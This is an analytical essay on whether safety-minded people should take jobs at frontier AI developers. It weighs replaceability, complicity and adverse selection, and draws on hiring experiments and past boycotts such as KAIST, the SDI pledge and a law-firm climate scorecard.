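Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells people who already work at AI companies to quit. In 2016 she thought it was worth trying to place safety-minded people at OpenAI. She believes they had lost any real influence by the time ChatGPT set off a commercial race, and that one new employee can't change a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy. She thinks the worst harm is that people who work at a developer, hope to, or have friends there hold back from warning the public. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied under her post that she had overstated this. He thought people who want jobs in AI policy feel more pressure to keep quiet, and that working at a developer can give someone's warnings more weight.

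Rogero and Elmore both work for organisations that want outside pressure on developers. Rogero writes and edits for the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to its staff page *Joe Rogero*, and he lists MIRI among the places to work instead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, Elmore founded PauseAI US. Her organisation campaigns for a pause.

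The case for choosing by company is strongest for ordinary jobs. A recruiter or an accountant affects AI risk almost entirely by helping the company succeed, so the job does good only if the company does. According to 80,000 Hours, a responsible developer could set safety practices that others copy, use its early models to study risks, give credible warnings and press governments for useful laws, and most of this works better if the developer is at the frontier. But 80,000 Hours also points out that the same commercial pressure acts on every developer and makes them behave more alike. Someone who chooses by company needs to know that her employer makes the world safer, and ranking above its rivals isn't enough to show that.

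80,000 Hours mostly judges jobs by role. It favours jobs, such as those in security or research on controlling AI, that directly address severe risks, and it advises against most others unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. Its advice draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The advice last had a major update in August 2024, so its comments on particular companies are out of date, but most of its reasoning about roles is still current. 80,000 Hours also lists vacancies at these companies, which some critics think it should stop doing. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded.

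Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued for working at a frontier developer when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' podcast in July 2025. He thinks a competitive developer can invent cheap safety measures that rivals will copy, attract recruits by acting responsibly so that rivals have to do the same, and tell the world what its models can do. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of other people want to race.

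He has the strongest conflict of interest of anyone here. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who according to 80,000 Hours owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He called himself "not exactly a neutral party" and said that nobody would see him as independent even if he worked at a nonprofit. He therefore gives up less perceived independence by working at Anthropic than most people would, so his choice is a poor guide for them. He also said that he doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should go there.

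Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the same foundation for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document on how its model Claude should behave. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan to prevent it. He joined because the work suited him unusually well and because he wanted to see frontier development at first hand. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he doesn't regard that as decisive. In his view, a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, but the effects of her own work can outweigh this. Anthropic pays him a salary and equity, and he showed the company his announcement before publishing it.

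Because of these connections, the views of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky and Carlsmith aren't three independent judgements in favour of working inside. Karnofsky's claim about rivals also looks weaker than it did in 2025. He denied that developers were stuck in a race they would all prefer to slow down. But in 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said they would support slowing or pausing if the others did too, which sounds a lot like that kind of race. Such statements are easy to make, though, and one developer that ignored an agreement might be enough to keep the others racing.

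### Three job offers from one developer

Suppose a developer offers three jobs. A pretraining engineer would work on the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. A security engineer would protect the model weights and contain the company's own AI agents. A communications officer would write announcements and answer journalists. Six considerations apply to each offer.

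**Speeding up dangerous work.** 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies bring transformative AI closer and so leave less time to make it safe. In 2024 it thought that people who train larger models do this most, and people who refine finished models or build products do it less. That difference has probably shrunk because developers now also do very large runs of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The pretraining engineer speeds up the work directly, and the communications officer does so by attracting customers, investors and recruits. The security engineer may also speed it up a little. For example, OpenAI resumed frontier training in October 2026 after strengthening the defences around it, so the people who built those defences helped training restart.

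80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb not to take work that mainly accelerates AI progress, though it takes seriously two ways that faster progress could sometimes be safer. If computing power kept growing while research stood still, a later breakthrough might cause a sudden jump in capability, giving society less time to adapt. A careful company that moved quickly might also keep a reckless one out of the lead.

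The security engineer has by far the best case for reducing risk directly, since protecting the weights helps even at a careless company. Karnofsky points out that security staff can also stop someone from secretly training a model to serve a particular person or group. The communications officer could help by getting the company to disclose incidents sooner. At OpenAI, she might have shortened the delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, if she had known about it and had enough authority. The pretraining engineer might notice a dangerous behaviour early, but that wouldn't be her job.

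80,000 Hours treats influence on colleagues as a bonus and advises against taking a job mainly for it. It thinks colleagues listen more to critics who are very good at their jobs, and that someone who argues badly for caution can make caution look foolish. Jason, a commenter on Elmore's post, observed that the influence people in a group exert on each other must equal the influence they receive. Almost everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, and they can't all be right. A new employee joining a team with settled views is more likely to be wrong about this than the team's leader is. The security engineer may have an advantage, because if she has the power to stop an insecure system from running, she doesn't need to persuade anyone.

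**Skills.** 80,000 Hours thinks these companies are among the best places to learn about AI, and that for someone early in a career this can matter more than the job's immediate effects. Rogero disagrees, saying that anyone a frontier developer would hire as a machine learning researcher could already do good research elsewhere, and that these companies offer little mentoring. One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers defended even capability jobs as training for later safety work. About 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by only about 1/6,000, while the skills gained might help safety research much more. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical work. The plan also depends on the person leaving, and some later employers, such as governments and outside evaluators,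 may distrust a former employee who still holds shares in the company.

**Pay and changing beliefs.** Developers pay very well and reward people for staying, so some employees stay after concluding that they should leave. Carlsmith accepted equity, although he acknowledged that he would lose money if Anthropic chose safety over commercial success. He wanted to be able to donate, support a family and fund his own projects. He intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. Colleagues can also change an employee's beliefs for bad reasons, since most of them chose the company because they believed in it. The communications officer may be most exposed to this, because she has to make the company's case every day.

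Outside the frontier developers, the pretraining engineer could join a nonprofit that tests models, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a company that builds applications without advancing frontier capabilities. The communications officer could do similar work for many other employers. The security engineer has fewer alternatives, because the developers hold the model weights that most need protecting. Developers also offer better models and more computing power than most outside organisations, though this gap has narrowed for METR's researchers since Anthropic gave them wide access.

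| | Pretraining engineer | Security engineer | Communications officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up dangerous work | Directly, as the purpose of the job | A little, by making it easier to continue training | Indirectly, through customers, investors and recruits |
| Direct risk reduction | Little | A lot, if managers act on what she finds | Some, if she can affect what the company discloses |
| Influence on colleagues | Only by persuasion | More, if she can stop an insecure system | Mostly over wording |
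| Skills | Deep knowledge of models, useful for safety research | Useful almost anywhere | Knowledge of the industry, perhaps at some cost in outside trust |
| Pay and changing beliefs | High pay, and colleagues who want faster progress | High pay, but a job that rewards finding faults | Daily practice in defending the company |
| Alternatives outside | Many | Fewer | Many |

### If someone else would take the job anyway

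The pretraining engineer may reply that the company will fill the post whether or not she applies, so refusing it would achieve nothing. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the fullest defence of this reasoning. On this view, the difference a person makes is what she does minus what her replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, the difference she makes is one life a week.

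MacAskill then applies this to jobs that cause harm. He imagines an engineer at a petrochemical company who gives away most of her salary. If she refused the job, someone else would take it and the company would emit just as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she accepts, and the people who receive her donations are better off. She might even reduce emissions slightly, since she cares about them and a typical petroleum engineer doesn't. MacAskill argues that if the people at risk from climate change understood this, they would all ask her to take the job.

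This argument holds only if she does no more harm than her replacement. When her work would also change who suffers the harm, MacAskill wants the harm to be an unintended side effect. If she would do as much harm as her replacement or more, he also wants a much greater benefit to outweigh it. He doesn't defend careers such as contract killing. He considers only which job is better for other people, not what a person is obliged to do. One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

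The pretraining engineer can't easily follow his example. Her employer expects her to do the potentially harmful part of the job well, and chose her over other candidates for that reason. 80,000 Hours' main reply to the replaceability argument is that someone who gets an offer has reason to think she would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of talented people, and that one more hire therefore increases the total work done. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in a decision, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing a job you believe is harmful, even if somebody else will do it.

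Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the simple calculation ignores what your replacement would do if you took the job. Suppose you would do 100 units of capability work a year at Developer A, and the runner-up would do 90. By the simple calculation, you add 10. But if you take the job, the runner-up goes to Developer B and displaces someone who would have done 80 units there. That person goes to Developer C and displaces someone who would have done 60, who leaves the industry to work for a bank. If everyone is equally productive wherever they work, the three developers together gain 40 units, your 100 minus the 60 they lose to the bank. If Developer C had a vacancy that it couldn't otherwise fill, nobody would leave and your decision would add the full 100.

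Replaceability also reduces the good that a person does by taking a job. If the runner-up for the security job is nearly as able and careful as the person who gets the offer, that person does much less good by accepting than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours says that many risk-reducing jobs are very hard to fill, which makes a good candidate more valuable. But an applicant can't fairly count her replaceability when she estimates the harm she would do and then ignore it when she estimates the good.

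Replaceability also can't settle whether safety-minded staff should leave as a group. Karnofsky and Elmore both think developers would keep racing if all such staff left. Karnofsky still thinks the departures would be bad, because the world would lose safety measures that only competitive developers can create and spread. Elmore thinks those staff achieve little where they are and would achieve more by speaking out. The two writers disagree mainly about how useful safety work inside a developer is.

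### George's job offer, and complicity

In a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which MacAskill discusses, George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal, so George would slow the weapons' development by accepting. Williams still thinks George has a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the job would violate his deepest moral commitments. A theory that considers only outcomes leaves out the fact that George himself would be making the weapons.

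Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In a companion case, Jim can save 19 people by killing one person who would otherwise die with them, and Williams thought Jim probably should. He objected to theories that make this an easy decision.

MacAskill accepts that Williams may be right about George, but thinks many people who consider a controversial job are in a different position. Some have no deep commitment against it, and others have one that is based on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner might refuse to work for an oil company even though she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her pay. MacAskill's example of integrity is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx.

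The pretraining engineer has a weaker case for accepting than George does, because he would slow the work down and she would probably speed it up. If she believes the company's work is wrong, anyone who thinks George should refuse should think she has even more reason to. If she sincerely believes the company makes the world safer, she has no commitment against the work to betray.

Integrity is about a person's own commitments, while complicity is about her part in a wrong that others also commit. She is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong, even if it would have happened without her. If ten soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him, no single soldier makes a difference. If responsibility required making a difference, nobody would be responsible for his death, which can't be right. Each soldier is responsible because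 he took part in the killing. Similarly, if a thousand engineers build a system that their company has no right to build, none of them is excused because the other 999 also took part.

People can easily underestimate this kind of responsibility. A post on the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford, which criticised MacAskill's argument, observed that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while the harm feels less personal because they share responsibility for it. An engineer who donates half her salary may therefore feel better about her job than she should.

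If complicity had no limits, however, even the company's cleaners and everyone who pays for its chatbot would be guilty of it. How complicit someone is depends on how much she contributes to the wrong itself, what she knows and what she intends. The pretraining engineer helps to build the dangerous system. The communications officer is most clearly complicit if she misleads people about it. The security engineer supports the same company, but most of her work goes into preventing the harm.

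An employee is complicit only if the company is doing something wrong, and Karnofsky denies that competing at the frontier is inherently wrong. He accepts that racing would be wrong if developers would all slow down together, but thinks too many of them would race regardless. This is a good reply to people who accuse him of undermining cooperation, but a weaker one to someone who thinks no company may expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, whatever its rivals do. Carlsmith partly agrees with that objection. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. So at least one defender of working at a frontier developer relies on replaceability to justify the company as well as the job.

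### When a tiny chance seems to outweigh everything

Some people think all these considerations are trivial compared with the stakes. Someone replying to Rogero argued that it would be an incredible achievement for a new employee to raise the odds of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01%. If a bad outcome would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, that increase of 1 in 10,000 would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count.

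An employee who lowers humanity's odds of survival from 20% to 19.99% causes 800,000 deaths in expectation. Multiplying the change in odds by 8 billion people shows how much is at stake, but not whether the job raises or lowers the odds.

A small side effect can make a job do more harm than good. Suppose that each extra year of preparation before dangerous AI arrives would raise the odds of a good outcome by one percentage point. If a safety researcher's work improved the odds by 0.01 points but also brought dangerous AI forward by about three and a half days, the two effects would cancel out. Some safety research could bring dangerous AI forward because it makes models more useful and easier to sell.

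The same assumption implies that a pretraining engineer does great harm. Suppose a thousand engineers are equally responsible for bringing dangerous AI forward by a year. Each has brought it forward by about nine hours and lowered humanity's odds of survival by 0.001 percentage points, an expected loss of 80,000 lives. Hardly anyone would describe an ordinary engineer's work that way, but someone who uses this arithmetic to call safety researchers heroes has to accept it for engineers too, or explain why it works only for tiny gains.

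These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a change of 0.01 points in the odds of human survival. Someone who is 55% sure that her job would raise the odds by that much, and 45% sure that it would lower them by the same amount, should expect a gain of only 0.001 points. Even that gain depends on her being right that the job is more likely to help than harm, which is the more flattering view. If she could raise the odds by 0.002 points with more confidence at a nonprofit, the nonprofit would be the better choice by the same arithmetic.

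### Reaching a decision

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* is more cautious. It advises against jobs that directly cause serious harm, even if they seem to do more good overall and even if someone else would take them. Its reasons are that harm to reputation and character is easy to miss, and that people tend to overestimate the benefits of whatever looks best to them. MacAskill is one of its authors, so he has qualified how people should use his own argument. The article makes an exception if the person is highly confident that the benefits are about 100 times the harms (or 10 to 1,000 times, depending on the reader's moral views). The calculation about 8 billion lives shows enormous potential benefits but gives no reason to be confident in them.

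Benefits two to five times as large as the harm may be enough if the harm is only a side effect, but 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people harmed consent and whether the arrangement is just. A pretraining engineer doesn't intend any harm, but the public hasn't agreed to the risk. If she thinks that risk is serious, she should probably decline the offer unless she believes that the company reduces the overall risk by staying at the frontier, and that making its models more capable helps it do so. Even for Anthropic, this is hard to believe with much confidence, given its low grade for existential safety in the AI Safety Index.

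The security engineer can usually accept the job, even at a low-ranked company, provided she would have the authority and resources to fix the problems she finds.

The communications officer's decision depends most on the company. She could help the public understand the risks if the developer admits its mistakes promptly, but if it hides them, being good at her job would make things worse. She should ask whether she would see the safety staff's findings, and what would happen if she refused to publish a statement she thought was misleading.

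Anyone who accepts the job should decide in advance what would make her leave. Jason suggested committing publicly to such limits, living well below the salary and keeping enough friends outside the company. She should also check from time to time whether the job has changed. 80,000 Hours has heard of developers encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles. A security engineer whose manager moves her to speeding up training runs should judge the new role as she would a new job offer.

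## What happens when people are told to stay away from an employer

Someone who publicly advises thousands of applicants to avoid a company has to consider effects on the company that one applicant turning down a job can mostly ignore. The advice may change how fast the company hires, whom it hires and how its existing staff behave. Nobody seems to have measured these effects at an AI developer. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with paid volunteers and from boycotts in other fields.

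### How advice could help or backfire

If enough good candidates refuse, the company has to leave posts empty for longer or pay more to fill them. Adam Smith thought opera singers earned so much partly because people looked down on their profession. Tobacco companies have told shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder. At an AI developer, slower hiring could delay more capable models and give safety research time to catch up, unless rivals speed up.

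Advising people not to work for a company can also damage its reputation with customers, investors and legislators. A few refusals by famous researchers may do more damage of this kind than hundreds by people who aren't well known.

Existing staff hear the same criticism as applicants and may demand changes, with more leverage if the company is already struggling to recruit.

The main danger is adverse selection. People who care about safety are the most likely to heed a warning about it, so they may stay away while everyone else applies as before. The company may also become less willing to give access to outside evaluators who tell people not to work there, and employees who feel accused may stop talking to critics. People who still want to do frontier research may instead join a worse developer that the advice doesn't mention.

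### One hundred likely recruits

Suppose a developer is about to recruit 100 people, 60 of whom care strongly about safety. Public advice deters 30% of those 60 and 5% of the other 40, leaving 42 recruits who care strongly about safety and 38 others. The developer has lost 20% of its recruits, and the share who care strongly about safety has fallen from 60% to 52.5%.

Whether that is good or bad depends on how much risk each person adds or removes. Say every recruit adds one unit of risk by helping to build more capable models, and every careful recruit also removes half a unit. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the developer fills the 20 empty posts from a similar pool of people who have heard the same advice, or entirely with people who don't care strongly about safety.

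| Hypothetical case | Careful recruits | Others | Careful share | Units of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 40 | 60% | 70 |
| Advice, posts stay empty | 42 | 38 | 52.5% | 59 |
| Advice, posts refilled from a similar pool | 52.5 | 47.5 | 52.5% | 73.75 |
| Advice, posts refilled with less careful people | 42 | 58 | 42% | 79 |

Advising people not to work for a developer reduces risk if the posts stay empty and increases it if the developer refills them all. If the developer recruits from the pool of similar candidates, the advice still reduces risk as long as the developer fills no more than 14 of the 20 posts.

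The result also depends on how much risk each careful recruit removes. If each removed more than about 1.1 units, the advice would increase risk even if every post stayed empty. That is plausible for a security team, but much less so for pretraining engineers who happen to worry about AI.

The calculation so far leaves out where the 20 deterred people go. If they all took newly created jobs at a rival and did the same work there, they would add back 11 units, and the total would return to 70. If the rival's managers ignored safety concerns, so that each careful recruit removed only 0.2 units, the total would be 75.4. Advice against one company could therefore slow that company down and still leave the world slightly worse off. The advice does more good if the people it deters leave frontier development, for instance to work for an outside evaluator.

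### Refusing work even when refusal changes nothing

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested adverse selection directly with a laboratory experiment in Zurich, in which paid volunteers competed for jobs. They first measured each person's scruples with a game in which players could earn more by lying, at the expense of another player and a charity.

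In the first experiment, 240 people bid for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. Some groups bid for a harmful job, recommending the worst of ten options to a client while claiming it would save the most children. A client who followed the advice lost money and reduced a donation for malaria treatment. Others bid for a job giving honest advice. When the job was harmful, people who had lied for gain in the game offered to work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest, and they got work about 27 percentage points more often. When the job was honest, there was no significant difference.

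The refusals also raised pay for the harmful work by an average of 2.58 Swiss francs per job and reduced the number of jobs workers did by about 1.2 per round. Standard theory had predicted a wage of no more than 2.90 francs. So the refusals reduced the harm but left more of the remaining work to less scrupulous people, much as in the second row of the table.

The second experiment, with 354 people, resembled the case in which the company refills its posts. The harmful job was to send Americans a false statement about gun deaths among children and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Four jobs were always available, and participants knew that simulated workers would take any that people refused. They also knew that anyone hired could give up 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller. Someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and reduced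 the transfer.

Scrupulous people still bid for the harmful job less often than the others did (79% of the time against 97%), and the others were about 21 percentage points more likely to get it. One participant left the room and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not affect the donations. This makes it harder to judge advice by how many people follow it, because scrupulous people may refuse a job to avoid being involved, even when refusing achieves nothing and they could have done some good by accepting.

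The researchers expected people who took the harmful job to show little restraint, but those people paid to reduce the harm 17 percentage points more often than people in a beneficial job paid to increase the benefit. Higher wages may explain part of this gap, which fell to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for pay. Across both jobs, more scrupulous people were still more likely to pay to reduce the harm or increase the benefit, doing so 40% of the time compared with 16% for the others. A company that loses scrupulous applicants probably becomes less careful, although the people it hires instead may still behave better than their critics expect.

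Outside the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues compared Swiss wages with ratings of how immoral people thought each industry was. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. They adjusted for factors such as workers' age and experience, but other features of those industries could still explain the gap.

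The direction of the sorting probably carries over to AI researchers, but its size may not. The volunteers were bidding for a few francs in a session of at most an afternoon, and turning down work didn't mean giving up a career or colleagues. Almost everyone in the second experiment also disapproved of the harmful job, whereas AI researchers who worry about catastrophe disagree about whether working at a developer is wrong. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's case for safety work inside a competitive company could hear the criticism and apply anyway, which would weaken adverse selection. The simulated workers are also a poor model for senior research posts, which few people can do, but a better one for junior posts with hundreds of qualified applicants.

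### Employers that advertise good works

A good reputation can help an employer recruit, and advice against a developer works partly by taking that reputation away. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List set up their own firm, advertised real jobs, and varied both the pay and whether job seekers learned about the firm's socially oriented work. In their data on more than 1,100 job seekers, advertising this work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

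If a warning cancelled an advantage of that size, a developer that would have had 125 applicants would have 100, a drop of 20%. The developer might not notice the drop if it had 50 qualified applicants for each post, because it could lose ten of them and still fill the post, though with a weaker candidate if the ten included the best.

The strongest candidates might be the most likely to stay away. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) reports experiments on online labour markets in which people would accept lower pay from a socially responsible employer, and the highest performers gave up the most. If elite AI researchers are similar, a damaged reputation would hurt a developer more than the fall in applications suggests. But strong performers in short online jobs differ in many ways from researchers choosing between several extremely well-paid offers.

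Two other findings make a good reputation look less valuable. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that a social responsibility message led 20% more of them to shirk their main task. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. In the Zurich experiment, the beneficial job attracted no more scrupulous people than a neutral one and paid about the same. Participants avoided bad work more strongly than they sought good work, so a developer may lose more from being seen as reckless than it gains from being seen as responsible.

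The most useful lesson of these hiring experiments for AI researchers is that an employer's reputation can affect who applies as well as how many people do. The experiments provide little evidence about a field in which two developers can both advertise themselves as the responsible choice.

### A boycott that ended within days

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. On 4 April more than 50 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott. According to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, they pledged not to visit KAIST, host its staff or take part in its research. They would stop if KAIST's president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018). They said they had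 already asked for this assurance privately without success.

The president replied within hours and promised that KAIST would do no such research. The organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott on 9 April. The South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’* reported that all 56 signatories would resume working with KAIST.

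The researchers behind the boycott got the statement they asked for, but possibly nothing more. The president also denied that KAIST had ever meant to build such weapons. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. The researchers may therefore have made KAIST publish a commitment it was already keeping, and if he was wrong, they had no way to check that the centre had changed course. Either way, later critics could hold KAIST to its public promise.

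The KAIST boycott ended quickly mostly for reasons that would not apply to an AI developer. KAIST's president could meet the condition in a sentence, without giving up the centre or its funding. A demand that a developer stop training more capable models would require the company to give up far more, and its leaders would have good reason to resist. The boycott was also too short to show whether anyone avoided working at KAIST or whether less careful people took their place.

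### Physicists who refused missile-defence money

The largest refusal of this kind among scientists began in 1985 and targeted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile shield. Organisers at Cornell and the University of Illinois asked researchers to pledge to "neither solicit nor accept" SDI money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that they included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

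That refusal rate is far higher than the one in the hypothetical above, but it still doesn't seem to have left the programme short of researchers. In the first months of 1986 the SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had enough money for only 10% of them. It could have lost more than half its applicants and still had over four proposals for each grant. Its chief scientist also said that most of the signatories worked in fields the programme didn't need. He had an obvious interest in playing down the pledge, but one of its organisers, Lisbeth Gronlund, agreed that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

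Even with many proposals, the office might have been choosing from a weaker pool if the best physicists had signed. The signatories included several of the world's most prominent physicists, among them Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg, according to Physics Today.

The organisers wanted to influence Congress more than the laboratories. They argued in their petition, which the American Physical Society reproduced, that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a dubious programme just when its supporters wanted more votes. Cornell's David Mermin thought every application for funds would amount to an endorsement, even with a disclaimer. The pledge helped make scientists' opposition visible, and members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, by 57%, to lend SDI no support. Its effect on the budget is harder to isolate, since the same scientists were also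 telling the public that the shield would be expensive and wouldn't work.

*Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) reported that organisers of the pledge at Princeton expected some signatories to suffer for refusing the money. Jack Ruina, who had deep doubts about SDI himself, warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. His objection also applies to AI. A junior researcher who depends on senior people for references may sign or stay silent to please them, and a count of signatures would then overstate how many people agree.

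The most useful figure for judging how refusals would affect an AI developer is its ratio of applicants to posts. The Strategic Defense Initiative could withstand thousands of refusals because it had far more willing researchers than it could fund. A frontier developer may also have more willing junior engineers than it can hire, but too few people who know how to run its largest training runs.

### Grading law firms by their clients

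The law students' campaign is the closest to advice based on a ranking. In October 2020, students at Yale published a scorecard that graded the 100 most prestigious American law firms on their work for and against fossil fuel companies. The scorecard followed protests at recruitment dinners held by Paul Weiss, which represented Exxon. Paul Weiss answered that it was committed to free speech and to representing its clients zealously.

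Two of the campaign's founders write in *Climate Accountability and the Moral Logic of Stigma* that they wanted to inform clients and recruits, and to use public shame as a weapon. They conceded that a few more students refusing to join Paul Weiss might not get rid of Exxon, but thought each refusal would add to the stigma. Hundreds of students from 47 law schools signed a pledge, according to The Nation's *You Can Refuse to Work for Fossil Fuel Companies*. One of the organisers told Yale Daily News (2021) that the group deliberately released its 2021 scorecard during the recruitment season.

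Later results give both sides something to quote:

| Scorecard | Top grades | F grades | Fossil fuel deals over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 As | 26 | – |
| 2021 | 3 As | 36 | – |
| 2024 | 7 As | Over 40 | $2.89 trillion |
| 2025 | 14 As | 38 | – |
| 2026 | First A+ | – | Over $2 trillion |

The students have said that the scorecard shows their movement is working, because fossil fuel deals fell slightly and renewable deals rose. The Global Legal Post's *Top 100 global firms’ fossil fuel-related deal work edges down, study finds* put the fall at $121 billion, or 4%, in the scorecard's 2024 edition. But that edition compared 2019–2023 with 2018–2022, so the whole difference comes from replacing 2018 with 2023. Interest rates and oil prices also changed a great deal between those two years. Clark (2026), in *Big Law continues to fail on climate work, students say*, reported that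 renewable work reached a record in the 2026 edition, but the rise could likewise reflect a growing industry that needs more lawyers.

The scorecard also measures only what firms do for their clients, so it can't show whether low-graded firms lost good applicants, had to pay more to hire them or ended up with lawyers who care less about the climate. Firms can also respond by recruiting earlier. Above the Law (2026) joked that this lets firms secure students before the students work out what the job involves. AI developers could do the same with internships and early offers.

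Still, the campaign has one advantage over a single boycott, which is that a firm that wants a better grade can see which work lowers it and compare itself with its rivals every year. Foley Hoag had an A for three years before it improved enough to get the first A+.

### What AI hiring data can show

The AI cases closest to these boycotts are public controversies, which can discourage people from joining a company without anyone formally advising them to stay away. This may have happened at Facebook, an older technology company. Former recruiters there said it struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Schneider and colleagues mention this but call it anecdotal.

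For AI developers, the most useful public figures track staff moves between companies. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also found that Anthropic still employed about 80% of its staff after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

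These ratios fit the idea that researchers prefer a developer with a better reputation for safety. OpenAI had lost much of its superalignment team the year before, and Jan Leike had gone to Anthropic. But Anthropic was also growing very fast, and a fast-growing company will take more people from its rivals than it loses to them. Its employees' shares were rising in value, which gave people a reason to join and to stay. The flow from Google DeepMind to Anthropic was even more lopsided, though Google DeepMind had no comparable scandal, so controversy at OpenAI can't be the main explanation for both ratios.

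Pay can also outweigh reputation. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI with exceptionally large offers, although its safety grades were much lower than OpenAI's. Those who moved for the money may also have cared about safety, but not enough to turn down the offer.

These figures all come from before the incidents and dismissals of 2026. Public letters and resignations from that year show that some staff were alarmed, but they don't show how many applicants stayed away.

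A developer could separate the effect of a controversy from that of pay by comparing acceptance rates for offers of similar value made shortly before and after the controversy, then subtracting any change at a rival over the same weeks. Suppose acceptances fell from 80% to 70% at the criticised developer and from 75% to 72% at the rival. The controversy might then account for seven of the ten points. To detect adverse selection, the developer would also need to know whether the people who declined cared more about safety than those who accepted. When candidates decline, developers could ask how much they care about safety, and an outside evaluator could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

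## Conditions for publicly advising people not to work at a lab

Nobody has good data on how many applicants a warning about an AI developer deters, or which ones, so anyone considering one has to decide whether it is justified without knowing its effect. Philosophers seem to have written little about this kind of job advice, but they have argued at length about boycotts and whistleblowing, which are similar in some ways.

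### From a private word to public shaming

An engineer with an offer from a frontier developer might ask a friend whether to accept it. The friend can find out what the job involves, the engineer can argue back, and bad advice affects only one career. The friend should be honest about her reasons and any stake she has in the answer, but she doesn't need proof.

Public advice needs more justification than private advice because it reaches thousands of people whose circumstances the adviser doesn't know, and it can damage the company's reputation even if nobody follows it. Most readers can't question the adviser, so she should give them evidence they can check. Similarly, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) says that whistleblowing raises the most ethical questions when the whistleblower goes public.

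In an organised boycott, people agree to refuse jobs at a company until it does what they ask. The organisers are trying to force a decision as well as inform people, and colleagues may feel pressured to join. The organisers therefore also need a demand the company can meet and good grounds to speak for the people refusing jobs.

Shaming current employees needs the most justification and will rarely have it, because it hurts people who may have had no say in what the company did and whose contracts may stop them from responding.

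Radzik (2017), in *Boycotts and the social enforcement of justice*, helps explain why the bar rises. She says boycotters may be avoiding complicity in a wrong, protesting against it, punishing the company or coercing it, and each of these is hard to justify for different reasons. Public job advice is mostly protest, combined with an appeal to avoid complicity. A boycott adds coercion, and shaming is a form of punishment. In a later book, Radzik argues that social punishment should press wrongdoers to make amends, and that whoever punishes needs the authority to do so. A stranger on social media has no obvious authority over an accountant at OpenAI, and it is hard to say what amends the accountant could make, short of resigning. But critics can fairly name an executive for approving a reckless release.

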